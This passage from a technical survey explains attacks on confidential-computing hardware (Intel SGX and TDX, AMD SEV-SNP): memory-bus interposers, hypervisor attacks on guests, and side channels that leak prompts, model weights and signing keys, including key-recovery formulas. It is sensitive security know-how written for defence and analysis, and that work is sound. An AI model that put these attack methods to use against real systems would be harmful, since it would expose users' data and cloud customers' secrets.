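Early SGX used a tree of counters to prevent attackers from replaying old data. The memory encryption engine kept a counter for each piece of protected memory, raised it at every write and mixed it into the encryption, so that repeated data looked different each time. These counters were stored in ordinary memory and protected by a smaller set of counters, and so on up to a top level that never left the processor. An attacker who restored an old block would also have had to restore every counter above it, including one inside the processor.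 This design kept the protected memory of early SGX small. Enclaves could use only about 90 MB of its 128 MB, according to *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017).

Intel abandoned the tree when it brought SGX to large servers, where customers wanted to run whole applications in enclaves. Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain the choice in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in March 2021. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so growing from 128 MB to 1 TB would take five more levels unless Intel also enlarged the storage on the chip. The engine has to fetch data from several levels to check one read, and this had already slowed programs that used a lot of enclave memory.

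Server SGX uses a spare bit in error-correcting memory to mark each 64-byte line that an enclave has written. If ordinary software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the processor disables SGX. Firmware also checks at start-up for aliases, where two addresses lead to the same physical location.

These measures protect against software attacks. Johnson and colleagues state that the server design has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks, and that it keeps data confidential only if the attacker doesn't watch "while the system is changing the data". Intel had documented this weakness more than four years before researchers exploited it on DDR5 servers.

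TDX offers two memory integrity modes. Logical integrity, the default, relies on ownership marks like those in server SGX. Cryptographic integrity adds a MAC for every 64-byte line, according to *TME-Box* (2024), and on a mismatch the engine returns a fixed pattern or raises an exception. This detects an altered line or one encrypted under another guest's key, but not an old line replayed with its old MAC.

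AMD's Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages but not from reading their ciphertext. On EPYC processors with Zen 5 cores, AMD added an option, ciphertext hiding, that blocks these reads. Neither measure affects a device on the memory bus, because it doesn't go through the processor.

| Design | Confidentiality against a device on the bus | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
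| SGX on PCs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SGX on servers | Partial | No | No |
| TDX, logical integrity | Partial | No | No |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Partial | Partial | No |
| SEV-SNP | Partial | No | No |

### Software attacks on ciphertext

CipherLeaks was the first attack to exploit deterministic encryption in SEV-SNP, and it required only control of the hypervisor. When an AMD processor pauses a guest, it saves the guest's registers at the same addresses every time, so identical register values produced identical ciphertext. The researchers compiled a dictionary of register values and their ciphertexts, and used it to recover secrets from cryptographic code. AMD fixed this by XORing the registers with a new random value at each save.

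That fix didn't protect the rest of the guest's memory. Schlüter and colleagues cite later work that used similar methods to leak neural networks' weights and inputs. Such attacks could recover only repeated values, because the hypervisor had to wait for the guest to write the same data again.

SEV-SNP encrypts memory with a tweak that depends on the address, so the hypervisor could learn whether two pieces of data were equal only by comparing their ciphertexts at the same address. Heracles got around this restriction by moving pages. SEV-SNP let the hypervisor request that a guest's page move to another part of memory, which cloud companies need in order to manage their servers, and each move re-encrypted the page with the new address's tweak. The hypervisor also supplies some of the guest's data, such as network traffic, so it could plant a guess in the guest's memory. It could then move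 the guess and the guest's secret to the same address, one after the other, and compare the ciphertexts. If they matched, the guess was correct.

Guessing a random 16-byte block would take 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which is infeasible. But programs often copy or change data one byte at a time, and an attacker who can isolate each unknown byte needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses per block. The researchers recovered passwords from the sudo and bash programs, keys from the cryptographic library Mbed TLS, and a web server's session cookies. They needed neither physical access nor a bug in the guest.

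Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Heracles in January 2025. In May, AMD published a firmware specification that lets a guest's owner restrict page moves, though it described this as a new feature, not a response to Heracles. The restriction makes it harder for a cloud company to manage memory efficiently. Ciphertext hiding would also stop the attack, but the researchers couldn't switch it on in their Zen 5 machines, so they couldn't measure its overhead.

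### From false module sizes to interposers

Intel processors return a fixed value when unauthorized software reads protected memory, so an attacker who wants the ciphertext has to get it from the memory bus. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used the bus to attack SGX, recording the addresses that an enclave accessed, which the processor sends unencrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) puts the earlier estimate of the equipment's cost at around $170,000. Operators of some networks that depend on TEEs had argued that such attacks needed a laboratory.

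The five attacks below cost far less. In the usual form of each, the attacker has physical access and also controls the host's software. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Disclosed | Device | Equipment cost | TEEs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | Altered memory module | Under $10 | SEV-SNP, and partly SGX on PCs |
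| WireTap | 2025 | Interposer that watches DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX on servers |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Interposer that redirects DDR4 | Under $50 | SGX on servers, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Interposer that watches DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX on servers, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | 2026 | Interposer that drops DDR5 writes | $159 in parts | SGX on servers, TDX, SEV-SNP |

At start-up, the processor reads a memory module's size from the module itself. The BadRAM attack made a module report more memory than it had, so the extra addresses mapped to real locations and gave the hypervisor a second way to reach a guest's pages. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers could forge attestation reports and insert backdoors into any SEV-protected virtual machine.

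AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two ways to exploit BadRAM without physical access: kernel-level control of a server with a non-compliant memory module, and control over start-up firmware updates. AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10. According to *Rogue Memory*, Intel's start-up check for aliases detected the attack, and the researchers couldn't exploit BadRAM on TDX or server SGX. AMD later issued a fix.

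The WireTap attack records memory traffic without altering it. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue slowed the memory bus of a server with third-generation Xeon processors so that second-hand equipment could keep up, and recorded ciphertext from an SGX enclave. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted the machine's attestation key. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that this took less than 45 minutes. An attacker with the key can forge attestation reports.

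Battering RAM got around Intel's check for aliases. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and begins redirecting memory accesses only after the check has finished. Keysight (2025) reports that the researchers could read and write plaintext in SGX enclaves and falsify attestation for SEV-SNP guests. The results probably differ because all SGX enclaves on a server share one encryption key, whereas AMD gives each guest its own. With a shared key, ciphertext taken from a victim can decrypt correctly in an enclave that the attacker owns. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both BadRAM and Battering RAM, concluded that the software fixes for BadRAM had left the underlying hardware exposed.

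### TEE.fail and the forged report

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and neither affected TDX. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues tested the attack on fifth-generation Xeon and Zen 5 EPYC servers, and Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. The attacker again has to control the operating system, in order to place the targeted data on the one memory channel, out of at least 16, that the interposer can watch. Published accounts of the attack's duration range from three minutes, in a report quoted by Schneier, to about 15 minutes, in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

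The main target was an Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. It signs with ECDSA, a common signature scheme that needs a new secret number, k, for every signature. The enclave handles k in small pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table. By matching ciphertexts against a dictionary, the researchers worked out which entries it picked, and so learned k. A single signature was then enough:

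d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

The signature consists of r and s, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Only k and the private key d are secret, so anyone who learns k can calculate d.

The server had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", when the researchers extracted its key. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification as "UpToDate".

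The forgeries also defeated GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's report to show that the GPU is in the same machine. With a forged processor report, Chuang and colleagues presented another machine's GPU attestation as their own, without needing a flaw in the GPU. They ran a notebook service and the front end of a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. In the hospital's case, every check would succeed, and the records and the weights would then go to an ordinary server, where the operator could read them.

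BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. Researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract the network's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They tested this on a non-production instance. Flashbots, which helps develop BuilderNet, replied that it had planned for such attacks and that they had not compromised any production system.

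On an AMD processor that supports ciphertext hiding, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a CVM. The OpenSSL code was constant-time, meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. This protects against timing attacks, but the team recovered the keys from the ciphertexts instead.

### DDRop and the missing writes

TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory bus, which an operator might notice. In September 2026, a team that includes several of the Battering RAM researchers published *DDRop*, an active attack on DDR5 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Its interposer runs at full bus speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly.

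DDR5's command format makes the redirection used in Battering RAM impractical. DDRop instead discards selected writes and hides the failure from the processor. The old ciphertext stays in memory and decrypts without error when the processor reads it back.

On TDX, the attack targets the page tables that the TDX Module maintains. The module clears a new table before using it. If the clearing writes never reach memory, the table keeps its old contents, which the attacker has prepared. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any physical address in the server. This step worked every time.

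In one demonstration, the team used this access to corrupt the control data of a victim's CVM. Because the victim has a different key, the corrupted data decrypted to random bits, and each attempt had a 50% chance of turning on the victim's debug flag. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory as plaintext through TDX's debugging interface and restore the original control data. The victim kept running, and its attestation looked unchanged. The attack worked only under logical integrity, because a MAC would have detected data written under the wrong key.

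Cryptographic integrity did not stop DDRop's other demonstration, because the researchers changed the control data of a CVM they had launched themselves, which has the right key. They replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and the TDX Module then signed a valid report for a machine with a backdoor. DDRop forges the measurement without extracting any key, whereas TEE.fail has to steal one, which Intel could revoke if it found out.

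The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers also replayed old data on server SGX and SEV-SNP, but their most damaging results were against TDX.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but say they never claimed their products would stop them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps physical interposer attacks out of scope, as the company had after WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gives the same reason for not fixing Battering RAM.

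The vendors have a reasonable engineering case, because their server TEEs assume that the operator guards the building, and an interposer is useless to someone who can't reach the machine. *TEE Anchor* therefore rates guarded data centres as more resistant. A technician acting alone would need control of the host's software as well as physical access, and a careful cloud company could give that control to other staff.

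The researchers answer that many customers wanted protection from the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "*even from the cloud provider*", and that a device could get into a server through technicians, tampering during delivery, or authorities who compel access. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in protection in networks that let anyone contribute a server, because the attacker may own the building that houses it.

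The researchers are right about how people use the technology. The vendors accurately describe what their technical papers promise, but those papers are a poor defence when the marketing tells customers that they no longer need to trust the cloud company. A cloud company that wanted its customers' data would already control the host software and have physical access to the server, and the $159 cost of the attack would not deter it.

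The vendors' threat models don't fully explain their decisions either. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack as outside the company's threat model but still supplies fixes, dated December 2025, as an additional layer of defence. AMD could repair that flaw in firmware, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the encryption engine in its existing processors.

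Some operators now want to prove where a server is. Flashbots is working on a way for BuilderNet to admit only machines in approved data centres, though users would still have to trust the data-centre company.

### What freshness would cost

A repair with less overhead would be to add a random value to each write and store it beside the data, much as AMD does for saved registers. Equal plaintexts would no longer give equal ciphertexts, so the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on would stop working. Battering RAM and DDRop would still work unless the processor also verified freshness, because an attacker could restore old data together with its old random value.

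Checking that data is fresh uses memory, bandwidth and time. *SecDDR* (2022) describes an 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes of data. At that ratio, the MACs for 1 TB of data would take up 128 GB, not including counters, though some of them could be stored in the spare bits of error-correcting memory. A tree in which each node covers eight below it would need 12 levels to reduce 1 TB of 64-byte lines to a single root. Keeping the upper levels on the chip and caching recent counters would avoid many of the extra reads. Caching helps least when a program repeatedly reads through a very large amount of memory from start to finish, as it does with the weights when running a language model on a CPU.

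Running a model on a GPU uses the processor's memory less, because the weights stay on the GPU after loading. Processor makers could also limit the integrity tree to a small region for attestation enclaves, page tables and control data. This would probably have stopped the forged reports in both TEE.fail and DDRop. It would not protect secrets elsewhere in memory, such as the key that Chuang and colleagues also took directly from an application's enclave without attacking Intel's. *SecDDR* proposes a design with less overhead, which protects the connection between the processor and the memory module instead of using a tree.

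Any of these fixes would need new hardware, and even a full integrity tree would leave memory addresses visible on the bus. The 2019 attack worked on SGX while it still had its integrity tree, because an observer could infer information from the order of an enclave's memory accesses even though the contents were encrypted.

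## Attacks by the host's own software

The host's software can attack a TEE without anyone opening the server. It runs on the same processor as the protected workload, decides when that workload runs, and configures much of the chip at start-up. Researchers have used each of these abilities to attack SGX, SEV-SNP or TDX.

Most of the attacks on CVMs need control of the hypervisor, and some also need control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. SecurityWeek says a rogue employee of the cloud company or a sophisticated intruder in its systems might have that control. Another customer might gain some of the same access. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in Linux's own hypervisor to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside a guest. Reading the host's memory is less than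 controlling the host, and the pages of any CVM on such a server should have appeared only as ciphertext. Confidential computing protects well against that kind of flaw, but less well against an attacker who can give the processor commands.

### Leaks through shared processor hardware

A modern processor runs instructions before slow checks have finished, and discards the results if a check fails. Researchers call this discarded work transient execution.

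Suppose a program requests a secret byte it isn't allowed to read, and the byte is 83. The processor may fetch the byte before the permission check is complete and start the next instruction, which uses the byte to pick one of 256 entries in a table that the attacker owns. This loads entry 83 into the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. When the check fails, the processor cancels both instructions, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of every entry, finds that entry 83 is the fastest to read, and infers that the byte is 83.

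Memory encryption does not prevent these attacks, because data in the cache is plaintext. SGX was especially exposed because the enclave that signed attestation reports for the whole machine ran on the same cores as other software. In Foreshadow (2018), the operating system marked an enclave's page as absent. This made the processor skip SGX's own check during transient execution and pass on whatever the innermost cache held. The attack extracted the machine's attestation key. After Intel had fixed that flaw, SGAxe (2020) obtained attestation keys again by capturing data as it left the cache.

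ÆPIC Leak (2022) read certain registers of the processor's interrupt controller, which returned leftover data from an internal buffer, including some from enclaves. It did not need transient execution. Downfall (2023) exploited an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory and could transiently pass on another program's data. All four attacks read data from Intel processors without altering any, so an attacker could forge reports only if the stolen data included a signing key.

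AMD's design keeps the signing key in a separate security processor, so leaks from the main cores' caches can't expose it. The guest's data still passes through those caches.

SKYFALL, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads some of that data. AMD's first-level cache can hold a piece of data in any of several slots. To save time, the processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address and does the full check afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with data from the wrong slot, long enough to leave a trace like entry 83. Attacks from 2025 used collisions between virtual addresses, the addresses that programs use. According to the researchers' summary, the processor also computes this hash for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, so the collisions can reach data that ordinary software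 cannot address.

The hypervisor reaches a guest's data by deliberately making the guest fail to start. By then the processor has cached part of the guest's saved state, and it skips the usual clean-up. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test guest on an AMD EPYC server processor. To get the key, they had modified the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which a real victim's kernel would not do. They say a hypervisor could instead advance the guest in tiny steps until the key was in the registers. This is plausible because a tool for doing so already exists.

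SKYFALL doesn't alter the guest or forge its reports. The researchers also recovered decrypted microcode updates and the protected memory of the server's most privileged firmware, both of which are outside the guest.

### Stepping through a guest one instruction at a time

The host can set the timer that interrupts a guest so short that the guest executes only one instruction before the hypervisor regains control. After each instruction, the hypervisor can check which memory pages the guest has accessed. If a cryptographic routine does an extra addition for every 1 in a secret number's binary form, the hypervisor can work out the number from the sequence of steps, without measuring power consumption.

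SEV-Step is a published framework for single-stepping SEV guests, which means interrupting them after each instruction, and several attacks on SEV-SNP depend on it. Intel built a countermeasure into the TDX Module. If a guest is interrupted suspiciously soon after resuming, the module lets it run for a random number of instructions before the hypervisor gets control. TDXdown (2024) defeated this by slowing the processor's clock, so that a single instruction took long enough not to look suspicious. TDXdown also showed that the countermeasure itself revealed how many instructions the guest had executed, and used this to recover signing keys from the cryptographic library wolfSSL. The attack reads secrets from TDX guests but does not change anything in them.

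The hypervisor can get finer detail from the cache. SEV-SNP lets it read a guest's memory as ciphertext, so the same data can be in the cache in two forms, encrypted for the host and decrypted for the guest. Giner, Neela and Gruss explain that AMD keeps the two copies consistent by removing one whenever the other is accessed. Their attack, Cohere+Reload, uses this rule as a side channel, because if the host's copy is gone, the guest must have used the data.

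A host can also use shared hardware to change what a guest does. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) attacks the stack pointer, a register that marks the top of the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its local variables and the addresses it must return to. AMD's cores have a unit that tracks this pointer, and an undocumented setting turns the unit on or off. Many server cores run two threads at once, but the core does not properly synchronise a change to this setting between them. A hypervisor on one thread can therefore shift the stack pointer of a guest on the other by a predictable amount, making the guest read the wrong variable or return to the wrong place.

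Zhang and colleagues found the setting on every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and the attack worked on a fully patched Zen 5. They used it to bypass OpenSSH's password check, to gain administrator rights in two different ways, and to recover a private RSA key. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a single faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit key. The reason is a shortcut in how programs compute RSA signatures. The public number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and many programs work out the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combine the halves. If a fault spoils only the half modulo p, the faulty signature s is still correct modulo q, and so:

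q = gcd(sᵉ − m, n)

Here m is the padded message, e is the public exponent and gcd is the greatest common divisor. Every value on the right is public or known to the attacker, who can therefore compute q and use it to derive the private key.

StackWarp needs both threads of a core to be active. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, explains that a customer can forbid this in the guest's launch policy and that the attestation report shows the setting. The operator would then have to leave one thread of each core idle while the guest runs, which makes the machine more expensive to rent out.

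### Interrupts the guest did not expect

The hypervisor has to deliver some interrupts to a guest, for instance when a network packet arrives. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor can also inject others, including an old interrupt that 32-bit Linux programs used for system calls. When this interrupt arrives, the guest's kernel performs a system call and writes the result to a register. If a password check has just put "failed" in that register, the result overwrites it, and the program can continue as though the password were correct. The attack bypassed authentication in OpenSSH and sudo on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

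WeSee, from the same group at ETH Zurich, works only on SEV-SNP. It fakes the exception that makes a guest's kernel share selected register values with the hypervisor. The kernel then responds to a request that its own programs never made, and releases data or accepts false values. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* groups the two attacks under one name because both exploit interrupt handlers written when a kernel could trust whatever delivered its interrupts. Both attacks let the host alter a guest and then read its secrets, but neither forges an attestation report. A guest kernel can be changed to reject these interrupts, so the fix does not require new hardware.

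CacheWarp, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, abuses an instruction that empties the processor's cache without first saving changed data to memory. The guest writes a new value, the hypervisor discards it, and the guest carries on with the old one. If a program starts with a variable set to "access allowed" and later overwrites it with "denied", losing the second write lets the attacker in. The researchers hijacked programs inside SEV-protected guests and raised their own privileges. In one test they recovered a full RSA key within six seconds, using the same mathematics as StackWarp. CacheWarp worked only on AMD processors whose microcode allowed it, but it ran entirely in software, whereas DDRop needed an interposer to lose writes in a similar way.

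Giersfeld and colleagues list two further attacks of this kind on SEV-SNP. BadAML used guest firmware that attestation did not cover, and CounterSEVeillance used the processor's performance counters to infer what a guest was doing.

### How a host misleads the security processor

The most damaging software attacks on SEV-SNP happen while the server is setting up SEV-SNP's protections. During setup, AMD's security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory. The table is stored in ordinary memory, and some of its entries protect the pages that hold it. Until those entries exist, another mechanism has to keep the hypervisor out of the table.

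*RMPocalypse* (2025) found a gap in that temporary protection. A barrier stops the main cores from writing to the table's memory during set-up, but they can still hold altered copies in their caches. When the security processor lifts the barrier, a cached copy can reach memory without passing either the old check or the new one. One 8-byte write to the right entry could compromise the whole table. The attack worked every time on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations that support SEV-SNP.

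Later attacks interfered with how the security processor reaches memory and left the barrier alone. The processor has no private connection to memory, so its reads and writes cross the Infinity Fabric, the network that links the parts of an AMD chip. Routing rules determine whether an address leads to main memory or to a device. On an ordinary server, the BIOS sets many of those rules because it knows which devices are on the board. SEV-SNP treats both the BIOS and the hypervisor as hostile, but AMD left them able to change part of the routing. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the researchers who found the problem, explains that the security processor can therefore send the correct write to the correct address and continue as if the table were in place, even though the write was misrouted or dropped.

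Schlüter, Wech and Shinde were the first to exploit this, in *FABRICKED*. The chip locks its memory rules before the BIOS runs, but a malicious BIOS can leave the separate device rules open. The researchers found that the fabric applied the device rules before the memory rules to the security processor's requests, even requests for memory. They redirected the writes that should have set up the Reverse Map Table to an address with no device behind it, and the fabric discarded them. The table kept the contents that the hypervisor had put there.

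Once the hypervisor controls the table, it can write to a protected page that holds a guest's measurement and its debug setting. As in DDRop, each attempt to corrupt the encrypted debug setting has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, so the expected number of attempts is two. Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 on average in 1,006 trials, and a successful attack took 1.59 milliseconds. With debugging on, the hypervisor could have the security processor decrypt any page of the guest. Forging a report was simpler. The researchers launched a legitimate guest, saved its encrypted measurement, and copied it over the measurement of a malicious one, which worked every time.

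The team tested only one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable board for older ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* also lists fixes for the embedded 7003 series, a Zen 3 product, so the flaw affected older chips too.

BreakFAST removes the need to control the BIOS. The hypervisor can't write to the chip's most sensitive settings, but the security processor can. Giersfeld and colleagues moved a device's addresses so that they overlapped ordinary memory, then requested a routine copy into that memory on behalf of a guest they had launched. The security processor checked the destination against its own map, which still listed it as ordinary memory, and used its highest privileges to write the data into the chip's settings. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a less privileged party gets a trusted component to misuse its authority.

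The team used this to switch off the checks that keep plug-in devices out of protected memory. An ordinary gaming card, a GeForce RTX 3080, could then write to a victim's pages. The team also forged measurements and turned on debugging, which worked in all 100,000 runs and took 3.2 milliseconds on average. They confirmed the attack on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor.

In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed a cache setting instead of the routing. The setting determines whether the security processor takes account of data in the main cores' caches. If it does not, the security processor can read old data, or write new data that a core later overwrites from its cache. A malicious hypervisor could enable debugging this way, insert code into a guest that had passed attestation, and bias the random numbers that the guest's kernel produced. The attack requires only control of the hypervisor,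 and it worked on the same two processor models as BreakFAST.

In November 2026, the same research group published details of Mior, an attack that again targets the routing. The team believes that the security processor now reads values back after writing them, so discarding the writes would fail. They therefore sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values. *Mior* (2026) reports that the start-up checks pass while critical protections remain unset. The missing entries included the one that protects the table itself.

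The Hacker News reports that the team enabled debugging in a guest that had it disabled, then read and wrote its memory, in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they made a malicious guest's attestation reports describe a harmless guest. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on, because that option restricts what the hypervisor can read directly, while the security processor did the decrypting. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device. The team ran it on one EPYC 9135 and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but could not change the BIOS on those machines.

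Gaining control of the BIOS is hard for an intruder who has broken into a hypervisor, because many boards accept only firmware signed by their maker and cloud companies don't let customers replace it. It is much easier for the cloud company, which often designs its own boards. The intruder would do better with BreakFAST or Staleus. AMD accepted that Staleus was in scope, but it has not done so for attacks that use devices on the memory bus.

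| Attack | What the attacker controls | Reads data | Alters data | Forges reports | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak | Operating system | Yes | No | With a stolen key | SGX |
| TDXdown | Hypervisor | Yes | No | No | TDX |
| SKYFALL | Hypervisor | Yes | No | No | SEV-SNP |
| StackWarp, CacheWarp | Hypervisor | Yes, through the altered program | Yes | No | SEV-SNP |
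| Heckler | Hypervisor | Yes, after a false login | Yes | No | SEV-SNP, TDX |
| WeSee | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | No | SEV-SNP |
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | SEV-SNP (Zen 3, 4 and 5) |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | SEV-SNP (Zen 5) |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | SEV-SNP (Zen 4 and 5) |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Not demonstrated | SEV-SNP (Zen 4 and 5) |
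| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Yes | Yes | Yes | SEV-SNP (Zen 5) |

Most of the table's entries concern SEV-SNP, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safer. AMD has published much of its security processor's firmware, and the researchers relied on it. Schlüter and colleagues gave up on similar experiments on Intel's platform because Intel documents neither its memory routing nor the code that checks it. Google security reviewers examined what a malicious BIOS could do to TDX and found no weakness of that particular kind, but they described the lack of specifications and source code as a problem. Staleus, at least, should not work on TDX, because TDX does not rely on a separate security processor.

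### What a broken CVM exposes on the GPU

Because the CVM directs the GPU's work, an attacker who controls the CVM can steal data without exploiting a flaw in the GPU. In the hospital's case, a host that could read the guest's memory could collect patient records as they arrived and the weights on their way to the GPU. If the weights were already loaded, a host that could write to the guest could change the inference program to copy them back out. The GPU would still encrypt the weights for the transfer, but the altered program could pass them to the host after the CVM decrypted them.

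This follows from NVIDIA's design, but the published demonstrations of the start-up attacks cover only the guest's memory and its attestation reports, and none includes a GPU in confidential mode.

A forged report is worse for the model owner than a leak from one running guest, because the host could use it to obtain the weights' decryption key through its own malicious CVM, without touching the hospital's machine.

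Even a slow leak can expose a model's weights if it reveals the disk encryption key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, while the largest Llama 2 model takes up about 140 GB. At one byte per second, an attacker would need about half a minute to extract the key and roughly 4,400 years to extract the weights. The operator already stores the encrypted weights on its own disks, so it needs only the key to read them. The disk key is therefore SKYFALL's most important result for AI, despite the modified kernel. Model owners can reduce the risk by keeping the key in the guest for as short a time as possible, though the processor must hold it at some point.

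### Prompts and weights that leaked through side channels

Researchers have attacked AI workloads directly in a few experiments. HyperTheft recovered neural networks' weights and CipherSteal recovered users' inputs, both by watching for repeated ciphertext in a guest's memory. These attacks rely on ciphertext in the CPU's memory, so they would not expose weights already on a GPU. Hiding the ciphertext from the hypervisor should also stop them.

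Prompts are harder to protect, because they pass through the CVM even when a GPU runs the model. Before a language model can use a prompt, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each one in a table. The memory it accesses depends on the text, so the pattern of accesses can reveal the prompt. Researchers have reconstructed prompts from TDX guests this way. A programmer could make every lookup touch the same memory, as careful cryptographic code does, but this slows the program, and inference software isn't usually written that way.

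Some leaks don't even require access to the server. Chat services send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides what each piece contains but not how long it is:

packet length = token length + a fixed overhead

An eavesdropper can subtract the overhead to get the length of each token in order. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess replies from these sequences. It reconstructed 29% of the replies from AI assistants and identified the topic of 55%. A year later, two Microsoft researchers tested an attack they called Whisper Leak on 28 language models. Their classifier used only the size and timing of the packets to pick out conversations on a chosen topic, often with near-perfect accuracy.

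Both teams studied ordinary chat services, not TEEs, but a TEE's replies cross the same networks, and its operator can see every packet. Services can pad the pieces to a uniform size, which uses more bandwidth, or send several tokens together, which adds delay. The hospital has an easier option. It doesn't need to watch its summary appear word by word, so the server can send the whole text at once, padded to a standard length.

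## Repairing a broken platform and trusting its vendor

Vendors can fix many flaws in TEEs with new microcode or firmware, though not the ones that interposers exploit. But an operator who wants to read its customers' data has no reason to install the fix, so customers need a way to tell repaired machines from vulnerable ones. Intel calls the process that provides this trusted computing base recovery, or TCB recovery:

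1. The vendor fixes the flaw and raises the security version number, a counter that belongs to each piece of microcode or firmware.
2. The vendor issues new certificates and publishes signed data on which versions are now out of date.
3. Operators install the fix, and their machines' attestation reports show the higher number.
4. Verifiers begin to refuse reports with lower numbers.

The last step can come long after the first. Intel releases its verification data as "early" on the day it discloses a flaw and as "standard" 12 months later. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel explains that a verifier gets the standard data by default. A verifier can also request a particular round of TCB recovery by number, which helps if an operator has installed one fix but not the next.

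Round 21 began on 10 February 2026 and covers flaws in the TDX Module. Intel (2026) rated them high severity, and one could let a hypervisor gain extra privileges. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the standard data will not include this round until 10 February 2027. A verifier with default settings would therefore still accept an unpatched server as up to date in December 2026.

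Intel justifies the grace period on the grounds that an immediate "out of date" status could cut off a large share of a service's users. That makes sense for a service whose users attest from many different machines, but not for the hospital, because a dishonest operator would have a year to exploit a published flaw. The hospital should ask for the early data and choose an operator that installs fixes quickly.

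### Why a repaired machine may be unable to prove it

A processor can run new microcode before its attestation reports show the new version. For some flaws, Intel counts only microcode that the BIOS loads at start-up, so the operator must install a new BIOS from the server's maker and restart the machine. For others, the operator can load the microcode while the server is running, but must then close every SGX enclave, update the version number and start the enclaves again. An operator can replace the TDX Module without a restart only if the hypervisor supports this.

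Mistakes in the verification data can also make a repaired machine look vulnerable. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel reports that in May 2025 Intel's service required a BIOS update for a flaw that a runtime patch should have covered. Operators who had installed only the patch couldn't get the best attestation result.

A vendor can also fix a flaw without raising the version number. When AMD released firmware in December 2025 to resist a physical attack, the package for its Milan processors left the bootloader's version number unchanged. A separate bit in the attestation report signals the fix. If the hospital's policy compared only the bootloader's version number, it would accept Milan servers with or without the fix.

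### How AMD ties a signing key to a version

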